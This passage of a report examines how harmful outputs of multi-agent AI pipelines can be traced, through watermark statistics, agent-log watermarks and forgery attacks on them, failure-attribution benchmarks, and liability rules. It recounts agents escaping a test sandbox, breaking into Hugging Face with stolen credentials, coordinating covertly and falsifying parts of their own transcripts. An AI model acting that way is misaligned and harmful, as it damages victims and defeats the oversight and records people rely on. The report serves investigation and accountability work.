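| 100 | 63% | 3.72 | 170 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 4.75 | 275 | 4,100 |

A 300-token letter would be long enough for the officer to search 10,000 suspects if it were A's original, but after one rewrite it would be too short to test even one reliably.

The officer also needs to know how likely a match is to be right. Suppose she has 500 suspects, each with a separate key, and exactly one of them is the originator. She has no reason to favour any of them. Assume that the text has been through one paraphrase in the same language, which is easier than her actual case, and that the rewriter added no mark. The watermark trained into open-weight models that Xue and colleagues tested was detectable in 32% of such texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The probability that a matching suspect is the originator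 is then

(1/500 × 0.32) / (1/500 × 0.32 + 499/500 × 0.01) ≈ 6%.

She would get about five false matches on average and have only a 32% chance of finding the originator. With unaltered text, the detection rate was 92%, but a match would still be right only about 16% of the time.

If the rewriter did add a mark and its key is also on the list, the officer has a 92% chance of finding the rewriter and at most a 32% chance of finding the originator. The rewriter's match is statistically a true positive, because the rewriter generated the final wording, so no correction for multiple testing would remove it.

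She would do better to narrow the list of suspects before testing any of them. If payment records reduced it to five, including the originator, and the rewriter added no mark, a match would be right about 89% of the time. But there would be a 65% chance that none of the five matched, and she could not take that as evidence that all of them were innocent.

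## Whether records held by different companies can be joined and trusted

A bank's payment records could shorten the officer's list of suspects, and logs held by several AI vendors could confirm a suspect. She would have to show that entries in different companies' records concern the same events, and that nobody changed the entries before she saw them. Hugging Face and OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, after the intrusion mentioned earlier.

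### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a break-in by an autonomous agent system that reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them with the test. When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

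On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Responders did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident when Hugging Face replied about the credentials.

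The credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because two thieves can have the same stolen password. The hostname pointed specifically to OpenAI, and the storage account was another exact match between the two investigations.

Credentials, hostnames and account names can link records without a watermark or a comparison of writing styles. They only work if copied exactly, so they stay the same however many agents pass them on. A scam letter contains fewer such details, but a bank account number or web address must also reach the victim unchanged. Two vendors could match their records on such a detail if it appeared in both. They would have no such detail to match if the operator added the payment details only at the end, in the instructions to agent D.

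The link also depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July was about agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had investigated related activity in late June and early July without recognizing its significance, and it admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### What OpenAI attributed to each model

OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that the company blamed GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable "pre-release model". The technical report later described the second model as an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

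OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the research model, including the main sequence of steps by which the agents gained control of Hugging Face's systems. It attributes a shorter list of actions to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

- One checked that exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and created a repository.
- Another repeated a break-in technique on a different server, but the system refused its attempts to go further.
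- Two others read small numbers of rows from protected datasets.
- One used an exposed credential to add a label to a repository at another company.

These agents also took part in a message board that the agents had set up among themselves.

The GPT-5.6 Sol in the test ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests in the product customers use. A log that recorded only the model's version would not have shown this difference, so an investigator also needs to know which safeguards were active.

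### The outside investigation

OpenAI held most of the evidence about how its models behaved, so its account needed an outside check. It invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

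They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI offered the last two visits so that they could examine fuller data. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could request data and interview researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model. OpenAI defined the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except for the cuts they point out.

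The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The board had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling them, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though a few may have run on other models.

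Agents chose their own names on the board, and one reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, so the investigators could not rely on a message's signature. Instead, they identified the agent by finding the action in the transcripts that wrote the message.

The investigators used the same method to test how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, though even a perfect result from a sample of 100 would be compatible with about 3% of messages having authors outside the set. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, so the investigators estimate that they cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the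 same server, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully.

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

The volume of material was a larger source of doubt. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception but doubt that they would have noticed one. They are less confident in their account than they would be for an incident small enough for people to read the transcripts themselves.

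OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the board, so comparing them could reveal an accidental gap more easily than a deliberate one. Evidence that OpenAI did not supply is a stronger check. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains that the company rebuilt about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public information and described many previously unknown agent behaviours. OpenAI could not have altered either source's copy of the evidence by changing its own logs.

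### Tracing ideas to the agents that had them

Wijk and colleagues could trace some ideas to a particular agent by combining messages, transcripts and chains of thought. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board on 8 July, after concluding that its task was impossible and that other agents might help. The next morning it suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent, 38148c, followed the suggestion, found working credentials on 10 July, and discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face on 11 July. That afternoon a third agent, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

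The chains of thought also helped the investigators distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same. In its reasoning, it described a crowded board and planned to introduce a new convention, but did not mention the earlier mailbox, so the investigators believe it had the idea independently. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox before making one like it, which is much better evidence of copying. From the message times alone, all three mailboxes would have looked like one idea spreading.

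Other origins remained uncertain. The agents eventually began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. The investigators found agents that had checked the first signature, but not the agent that introduced the system. They also named the agent that explained on the main board how to work out the test's secret answers. But agents on a smaller board, which had opened about five hours earlier, discussed this too, so the named agent may not have been the first to think of it.

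The record also starts too late to answer some questions. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but nearly everything the investigators reviewed dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI told them that switching to a new server on 6 July had erased the previous board. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may still exist. The report also says that the research model had been in training while an earlier board was active. An agent that seemed to invent something in July might therefore have been using something its model learned in training, and its July transcript would not necessarily show this.

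### When the log-holder wants to hide the source

OpenAI helped to identify its own models, but another company might prefer to conceal where its agents came from. In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a reseller that buys access to a developer's agent and sells it as its own, or claims to offer an expensive model while running a cheaper one. The reseller stores each agent's trajectory for billing, so it can edit the evidence that would identify the developer.

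In the running example, agent D's operator might have bought access through such a reseller. D's vendor would then see the reseller's account rather than the operator's, and the officer would need the reseller's records to continue the trace.

TRACE puts its signal in the agent's choices and in the structure of the log. It uses two separate watermarks because a reseller can both delete records and reword them. A signature can prove that nobody has changed a log, but the reseller can remove it and pass on an edited copy. Text watermarks don't help much either, because the log mostly records which tools the agent used and what happened, and the agent's original wording is largely lost.

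The selection watermark works as follows:

1. At each decision, the software lists the actions open to the agent, with the agent's probability P(b) for each action b.
2. It combines a secret key with the previous action to give each option a number r(b) between 0 and 1 that looks random.
3. The agent takes the action with the largest value of r(b)^(1/P(b)).

The exponent gives likely actions an advantage, so over many decisions the agent picks each action exactly as often as it would have without the watermark. But the winning action tends to have a high r. To test a log, someone with the key recalculates the numbers and scores each decision as −ln(1 − r). The average score is 1 in an unmarked log. With the watermark, it is 1.5 when the agent has two equally likely options, and still 1 when it has only one. For n decisions with a total score of X,

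z = (X − n) / √n.

An agent that made 22 choices between two equally likely actions would reach an average z-score of about 2.3, roughly the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Deleting a record affects the numbers only for the next decision, so the detector soon recovers.

The tally watermark uses the number of records rather than their content. A second key determines whether the software adds a redundant record after each decision. Rewording the log doesn't change the number of records. An unmarked log would match the pattern at any one decision about half the time, so the chance of a perfect match over 30 decisions is about one in a billion.

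Gao and colleagues tested TRACE on ToolBench, a set of tasks involving software tools. They deleted records of what happened after each decision, and they had a language model replace the recorded actions with plausible alternatives. The table shows the resulting z-scores.

| Change to the logs | Selection watermark | Tally watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 14.3 |
| 70% of the outcome records deleted | 4.1 | Below 2 |
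| Heaviest rewriting of actions | −3.5 | 14.3 |

Each kind of editing made only one of the two watermarks undetectable. A reseller could make both undetectable by deleting 70% of the outcome records and changing at least 60% of the actions, but the log would then bear little resemblance to the service the reseller was billing for.

These scores pool more than a hundred trajectories. ToolBench tasks contain only about 1.4 useful decisions each, and no method could reliably identify the agent from a single trajectory. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks take 23 to 25 decisions, one unedited trajectory was enough to identify the agent in about 85% to 94% of cases, at a 1% false-positive rate. The watermarks did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on either set of tasks, but the tally watermark added 11 or 12 records to each ALFWorld log.

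TRACE assumes that the reseller can't delete or invent decisions, because an auditor could compare the log with the developer's record of what the agent did. But a developer that has kept this record in full may not need a watermark to recognise its agent. The method is more useful when the developer kept only billing totals, or when an outside auditor wants evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. If the reseller ran a different model, the missing watermark would expose the false claim but wouldn't identify the model used instead.

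### Forged evidence against an innocent owner

An attacker can protect a guilty party by removing a watermark, or incriminate an innocent one by forging it. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a forger who collects many watermarked trajectories and learns which actions the watermark favours in each situation. The forger then edits an unmarked trajectory to favour the same actions, and a detector attributes it to the wrong owner.

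Rahaman and colleagues tried forging watermarks on 50 ALFWorld trajectories after letting the forger study 200 marked ones. Nine forgeries passed a test for the owner's mark when the watermark's key depended on the agent's previous actions, as in one earlier design. With two other designs, 17 and 41 passed. TRACE's selection watermark also takes its numbers from the previous action, so it may be vulnerable, but they did not attack TRACE.

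AgentAnchor prevents anything learned about its watermark in one session from carrying over to the next. It combines a secret key with a new identifier for each session and the general meaning of the agent's last three observations. The result determines which half of the available actions the agent should slightly favour. The watermark may therefore favour an action in one session and discourage it in the next, even in the same situation.

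To test a log, the verifier scores it with the real key and with M random keys, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random keys that score at least as well) / (M + 1).

With 999 random keys, p reaches its minimum of 0.001 only if none of them does as well as the real key. The verifier can check for a particular owner or choose among 256 registered owners, and it gives no answer if the evidence is too weak.

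With fresh sessions, one of the 50 forgeries passed the test for a named owner, and none led the verifier to choose that owner from the full list. Rahaman and colleagues had aimed for zero on both tests, so the method narrowly missed. When the forger had already seen the sessions it was imitating, 44 forgeries passed the first test and 25 passed the second. The protection therefore depends on never using a session identifier twice.

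The next table shows how well AgentAnchor identified the true owner after someone had edited genuine ALFWorld logs.

| Change to the log | Named owner detected, of 50 logs | Owner chosen from the full list, of 50 logs | Owner chosen from the full list, of 10 groups of five logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 10 |
| Observations moderately reworded | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| Second half deleted | 33 | 4 | 10 |
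| 30% of steps deleted | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Actions renamed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session identifier removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling five logs made up for most deletions and rewording. But a reseller could defeat the method by renaming the actions or removing the session identifier. The verifier would then give no answer rather than a wrong one, which protects innocent owners but doesn't help the officer. TRACE's tally watermark would survive the renaming.

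AgentAnchor also requires trust in several parties. Anyone with the secret key can produce a false match, so the owner and the verifier must both be honest. Someone must issue the session identifiers and keep a list of them. Rahaman and colleagues suggest the verifier or the marketplace where a session starts. The verifier must also accept the action probabilities recorded in the log. The tests used one small open-weight model and don't establish whether the watermark makes an agent worse at its job.

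Like the action watermarks described earlier, both methods need the trajectory itself, and a match would identify D rather than A.

### Self-hosted models

If the intruders at Hugging Face had used an open-weight model on their own machines, no vendor would have had transcripts. Hugging Face would still have had account names and hostnames, and could have asked the companies behind those accounts and hosts for their records. The police officer could likewise ask for records from the messaging service that carried D's messages.

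Tracing an account to its holder can lead an investigator to another victim, as it would have with two accounts in the July case. OpenAI found that the storage account belonged to someone whose credential had been exposed online. The agents had also taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had made accessible without a login.

Cloud providers could keep records of who rents the hardware that runs a model. These records might identify an operator even without a log of the model's output, but they would not cover operators who own their machines. The watermarks described earlier, which developers train into a model's weights, could help in some of those cases.

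Forbidding self-hosting would hinder investigators. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

### Vendors that don't search

OpenAI began its search because its own systems raised an alert. Another vendor might have had no alert, or might have decided that the matter did not concern it, and the canary protocol has the same weakness.

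A shared incident channel would let victims reach every participating vendor at once. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have submitted the stolen credentials, the storage account's name and the times of the attack, and each vendor could have checked its logs for them. OpenAI might then have found the connection that day instead of four days later. A legal duty to respond would bring in vendors that didn't volunteer, but somebody would have to decide how far back vendors must search and who would pay for it.

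Victims would not want to send working credentials to dozens of companies. They could send hashes instead, and each vendor could hash the credentials in its own logs and compare the results. Hashing protects long random keys but not ten-digit bank account numbers, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possibilities. For short identifiers, a trusted intermediary could make the comparison without showing either side the other's list.

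A match in a vendor's records could also have come from the victim's own investigators, because Hugging Face had tried to submit parts of the attack log to hosted models. The time of each match would help to distinguish the investigators from the intruders, because the intruders used the credentials before the investigators analysed them.

### Deleted or altered logs

A search can't find logs that the vendor has already deleted. An incident report could temporarily stop vendors from deleting matching records, even before a court decides who may read them. This would help more with an intrusion that the victim notices within days than with an investment fraud that takes months to come to light.

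Independent custody would protect records from the company they might embarrass. In the lightest version, a vendor or reseller sends an outside custodian a hash of each batch of logs as soon as it is complete. The custodian can't read the logs but can later show whether someone has changed them. The company can still delete the logs, and nobody can rebuild them from the hashes.

A custodian that held encrypted copies could prevent this kind of loss. A separate body could keep the decryption key and release it only for an approved investigation. This arrangement would cost more, and storing many customers' private conversations in one place would attract attackers. If an agent had falsified a transcript before the custodian received it, the custodian would preserve the false version, so investigators would still need to compare it with records from other companies.

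### Differences in legal access

The officer, the victim and an outside researcher can't obtain the same records. The officer may be able to compel a company in her own country to produce its records, but she will usually need help from foreign authorities if the vendor is abroad. In the running example, she might get B's logs within weeks and wait much longer for A's. The victim can get only what companies choose to share or a court orders them to release.

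Outside researchers depend on companies to invite them. METR and Redwood had unusually good access, but on OpenAI's terms. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A rule requiring outside investigation of serious incidents would reduce this pressure, because companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone.

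The police could use authorised requests as a common procedure across vendors and countries. A recognised authority would sign each request, which would specify the identifiers, the period and the suspected offence. The vendor would first preserve any matching records and confirm only that they exist. It would release the account holder's name after a court or equivalent body in the vendor's country had approved the disclosure. As with canary requests, vendors would log every request for auditors.

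Countries would have to agree on which authorities and offences qualify, and some would refuse requests from governments they suspect of pursuing journalists or dissidents. Even between countries that trust each other, court approval would probably take longer than the day OpenAI and Hugging Face needed once they were comparing information. It is therefore important to preserve evidence early, so that it isn't lost while the officer waits.

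## Whether a harmful output has a single originator

Even complete and trustworthy records may not point to a single model. Some researchers look for a decisive agent whose mistake turned a success into a failure. Others hold that harmless contributions can combine to cause harm. If they are right, tracing a text can show who supplied its words and content, and on whose account, without showing who is responsible for the harm.

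There is some evidence for each view. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. By contrast, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 transcripts in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

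Reid and colleagues also describe an imaginary contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately but doesn't mention a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that people can also combine models deliberately, splitting a harmful task across models that are each safe on their own.

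### A warning lost in a summary

Suppose the company in the running example is real but risky. Model A's letter describes it accurately and warns that investors could lose everything. B translates the letter faithfully. C, told to keep only the main points, leaves out the warning. D sends C's version to several hundred people, and one of them invests savings she can't afford to lose.

C's summary is the first harmful text in the chain, so C is the originator, although every statement in the summary is true and came from A. Most of the evidence in the text would mislead an investigator, because the company's name and the expected returns lead back to A. C's watermark, if any of it survived, would show that C generated some of the words, but not that it left out a sentence. The investigator would need a log of C's input and output to discover the omission.

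The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred without a given step. Without C's summary, D would have had nothing to send, so the summary counts as a cause. But so do A's letter, B's translation and D's messages, because a test that only removes a step makes every step in the chain a cause.

A better version replaces the step with a correct one. If C had kept the warning, the victim might not have lost her money. A and B made no mistake to correct, so C's step is the only one that would change.

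But the log doesn't show what C should have done. C followed its instructions, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay experiments showed that summaries tend to lose hedges. The operator could have foreseen this and told C to keep the warning, so the decisive mistake may have been the operator's. The victim might also have invested despite the warning, and we can't rerun her decision to find out.

### Two errors that were each enough

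Suppose model A falsely writes that the government guarantees the investment, and model B mistranslates a return of 12% a year as 12% a month. Either claim alone would have led the victim to invest.

| | B translates the return correctly | B misstates the return |
|---|---|---|
| A describes the risk correctly | No harm | Harm |
| A invents a guarantee | Harm | Harm |

A and B both made errors, and either error alone would have caused the harm. Correcting only one would not have prevented it, so the test clears both models.

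*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that can share responsibility between steps that interact. It reruns a step with the same model, measures how the outcomes shift, and divides the effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A Shapley value is the average amount that each error adds, over every order in which the errors could be introduced. With two errors, A's share is

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)],

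where v is 1 if that set of errors causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, φ(A) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and B's share is also ½.

This is more sensible than clearing both. But the shares would also be ½ each if the victim would have invested only after reading both false claims. A court might want to treat that case differently, because A's error would have been harmless without B's, but Shapley values would not help it do so.

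### Who&When

Who&When, the set of transcripts that Nian and colleagues used to test their agent keys, is the best-known attempt to measure how well models can find a decisive agent. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected its 184 transcripts from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer questions requiring web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The failures were wrong answers rather than harm to anyone.

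They define a decisive error by a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. The definition also assumes that every step after the correction is made correct too. In the example with two errors, correcting A's letter would therefore also remove B's mistranslation, while correcting B's translation would leave A's false guarantee in place. The definition would attribute the failure entirely to A because A's mistake came first.

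In practice, the labels are human judgements that nobody checked by rerunning the systems. Three experts divided up the transcripts and named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason in each. They discussed uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per transcript.

The experts' guidelines differed from the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the one with the most serious mistake, not the earliest. They had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Because the experts named exactly one agent for every failure, Who&When can't show how often a single agent is responsible.

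Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the experts disagreed about some of these before the discussion. Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of a mistake can be subjective. The final labels record only the consensus, so a model may be marked wrong for giving an answer that one of the experts originally favoured.

GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole transcript at once, compared with about 21% for guessing. It found the decisive step most often when it read one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time, barely above the roughly 12% for guessing. No single way of reading achieved both results. On the longest transcripts, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the decisive step.

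The models did better across many cases. For Magentic-One, every way of reading correctly identified the agent most often at fault. This would help a company decide which agent to fix first, but it is less useful to the police officer, who has only one case to solve.

### Counterfactual replay and spectrum analysis

Later methods try to improve on a single reading of the transcript. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used counterfactual replay to create training examples:

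1. A language model receives a failed transcript, any error messages and the correct answer.
2. It proposes a small correction to the earliest step, without giving away the whole solution.
3. The system runs again from that point.
4. If the task still fails, the model tries the next step instead. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the decisive one.

They also took successful runs, corrupted one step and reran the rest. If the task then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as decisive. They used more than 2,000 such examples to train a small model to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure from the transcript alone.

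In one example from the AgenTracer paper, agents gave the wrong answer to a question about which region sold the most infant formula. An untrained version of the small model traced the failure to a coding error at step 6. AgenTracer traced it to step 2, where another agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date, a mistake that became apparent only at step 11.

Errors like this are easier to find by following the information than by reading the steps in order. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) therefore works backwards from the failure through a kind of provenance graph. The graph's links come from what the agents cite in their reasoning, so a link would be missing if an agent used something without citing it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds that attribution accuracy depends on how a transcript is represented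 as well as on which model reads it.

Spectrum analysis comes from software testing, where a line of code that runs mostly in failed tests is a likely bug. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, applied it to agents with a method called FAMAS. They rerun the whole task 20 times, use a language model to group similar actions, and look for actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. If f failed runs contain an action, out of F failed runs and n runs that contain it, its basic score is

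½(f/F + f/n).

Suppose 12 of 21 runs failed, counting the original. A badly worded search that occurred in ten failed runs and one successful run would score ½(10/12 + 10/11), or 0.87. A planning step in all 21 would score 0.79. FAMAS then adjusts the score for how active each agent is and how often it repeats an action, which raised accuracy at finding the decisive step from 21.2% to 29.4%.

Spectrum analysis can handle two errors that are each enough to cause the failure, as long as they don't always occur together. If A's and B's errors each occurred independently in 10 of 20 reruns, 15 runs would fail and both errors would score 0.83. But FAMAS reports only the top-ranked action, and Ge and colleagues count a tie as a wrong answer.

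If C dropped the warning every time, all the runs would be harmful and every action that always occurred would have the same basic score of 1, so the score would not single out C's action.

The next table shows how often each method was right on Who&When without being given the correct answer to the task, although FAMAS requires data on which reruns succeeded.

| Method | Agent, automatically assembled systems | Step, automatically assembled systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
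|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| FAMAS | 55.6% | 23.8% | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | 67.4% | 44.4% | 69.7% | 28.0% |

*GraphTracer*'s results need some caution because its claimed margins over two other models match *AgenTracer*'s from a month earlier to two decimal places and don't follow from its own table. Even if the results are correct, the best method names the wrong agent about three times in ten and the wrong step more than half the time, which makes it useful for debugging but too unreliable for assigning liability.

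All these methods need a full transcript, which Nian and colleagues point out may not survive. FAMAS also needs every agent to be available for reruns and takes an average of 105 minutes per case. A company could do this with its own pipeline, but the police officer would need every vendor's cooperation, and some vendors might no longer offer the model version involved.

### More than one decisive step

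Newer models diagnose failures better, but their results also cast doubt on the idea that each failure has one decisive step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave 13 recent models the transcripts of 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model chose one step and a replacement action. Five times, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent finish the job. They then did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

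The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover on their own. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a replay method could therefore identify a harmless step as the cause of the failure because the second attempt happened to go better. Canale and Soulis found no reported placebo comparison for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including AgenTracer.

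Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. Each run involved a single agent, so these results don't show how well the models would do on a chain like the one in the running example.

In one failed run, an agent handling a late delivery sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models replaced that email, at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one under the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none. Both steps were decisive because changing either could make the run succeed. A benchmark that accepts only one step as the correct answer would mark the other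 wrong.

Which model ranks best also depends on which answer counts as correct. If Canale and Soulis had scored each model by how often it chose the step the other models chose most often, GPT-6 Astra would have come first, but it came eighth at repairing failures.

Omissions, such as C's missing warning, are especially hard to assign to a step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a judge model on failed airline tasks, many of which involved something the agent had not done. The judge usually chose an early cause, while the labels marked the step where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when it was told to use the labels' convention. Always choosing the last step would have scored 88%. Most of this judge's apparent errors came from a different definition of "decisive", though the effect may be smaller elsewhere because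 the benchmark contains many omissions by design.

Creating failures artificially avoids arguments about labels but can make the answer too easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a collection of such failures in which the agent's reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Choosing the last step that contained reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

Some new methods still look for a single origin. *ReCast* (2026) defines one target step for each failure, while acknowledging that other steps may also contain errors. This is reasonable if the aim is to find a good place to intervene, but an investigator can't infer that nothing else in the chain was at fault. Similarly, OpenAI's breakdown of the Hugging Face intrusion shows what each of the two models did, but not whether either would have succeeded alone.

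### Liability when agents choose their collaborators

The law often divides responsibility among several parties, but it usually assumes that someone chose those parties. Suppose company X makes agent D, and an honest investment firm asks D to tell its customers about a risky product. D chooses on its own to use company Y's translator and company Z's summariser, and the summariser drops the warning about the risk.

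In a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that several legal doctrines fit this situation poorly:

- The component-parts doctrine in product liability deals with products assembled from other companies' parts. It assumes that the parts are fixed in advance. X might count as the assembler, but its staff never chose Y's or Z's agent and may not have known that D would use them.
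- Respondeat superior makes an employer or other principal liable for what someone does on its behalf. It requires a principal who authorised the action. The investment firm authorised D, but may never have heard of Z.
- Joint liability can cover several companies that contributed to the same harm. To divide the blame, a court needs to know what each contributed, and many systems don't record what passes between agents.

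Rules that focus on developers have a similar problem. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't settle which company is responsible when three companies' systems interact. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the providers and deployers of AI systems, but perhaps none of them can see the whole chain.

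These arguments are strongest for accidental harm. In the original scam, the operator chose all four models and intended the fraud, so the main difficulty is finding the operator. Even in the accidental case, X designed an agent that hires strangers, and a court could hold X responsible for that choice.

### Accountability assigned in advance

Companies or lawmakers could decide who will answer for each role before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. Organisations that share an environment can agree on liability and how to handle disputes as a condition of taking part. Such an agreement wouldn't bind outside companies, so it would help less when agents deal with strangers on the open internet.

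Srinivasan suggests that legislators could set the rule instead, and gives three options. Suppose the victim lost €10,000:

- Under joint and several liability, she could claim the full amount from X, Y or Z, and the companies would settle the division among themselves.
- Under proportional fault, each company would pay according to its share of the blame.
- Under a rebuttable presumption, X would bear primary responsibility as the developer of the coordinating agent, unless it could prove that this was wrong.

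Proportional fault requires a kind of attribution that current methods do badly. The other two options let the victim recover her money without first proving which agent dropped the warning. They would also work if the harm had no single cause.

The main objection is that a company's role may have little to do with its fault. If X always pays, Z has less reason to keep logs or to fix a summariser that drops warnings. X would still want to prevent future claims, but might find it cheaper to pay this one than to investigate. If X can recover its money from whoever was at fault, an investigation is worth its cost K only when

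pL > K,

where L is the loss and p is the chance of passing it on. With a 30% chance of recovering €10,000, X would spend at most €3,000. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 worth of model access, so few individual frauds would justify anything comparable. X would also have a reason to stop as soon as it had enough evidence to blame another company, even if its own instructions were part of the cause.

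X could limit the problem by using only agents whose makers keep logs and agree to repay losses they cause. Srinivasan would go further and require a record of every handoff that lists the agent, its developer, its instructions and its output. The evidence would then exist regardless of who paid for the loss, but someone would still need a reason to examine it.

Separating compensation from the search for causes could provide that reason. X could pay the victim promptly under the agreed rule, and an insurer or regulator could study the records of many similar cases together. The Magentic-One results suggest that current methods are better suited to this kind of study, because they could identify the agent most often at fault but were unreliable in individual cases. If Z's summariser kept dropping warnings, the pattern could justify charging Z more for insurance or requiring a repair, without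 proof that the summariser caused a particular victim's loss.
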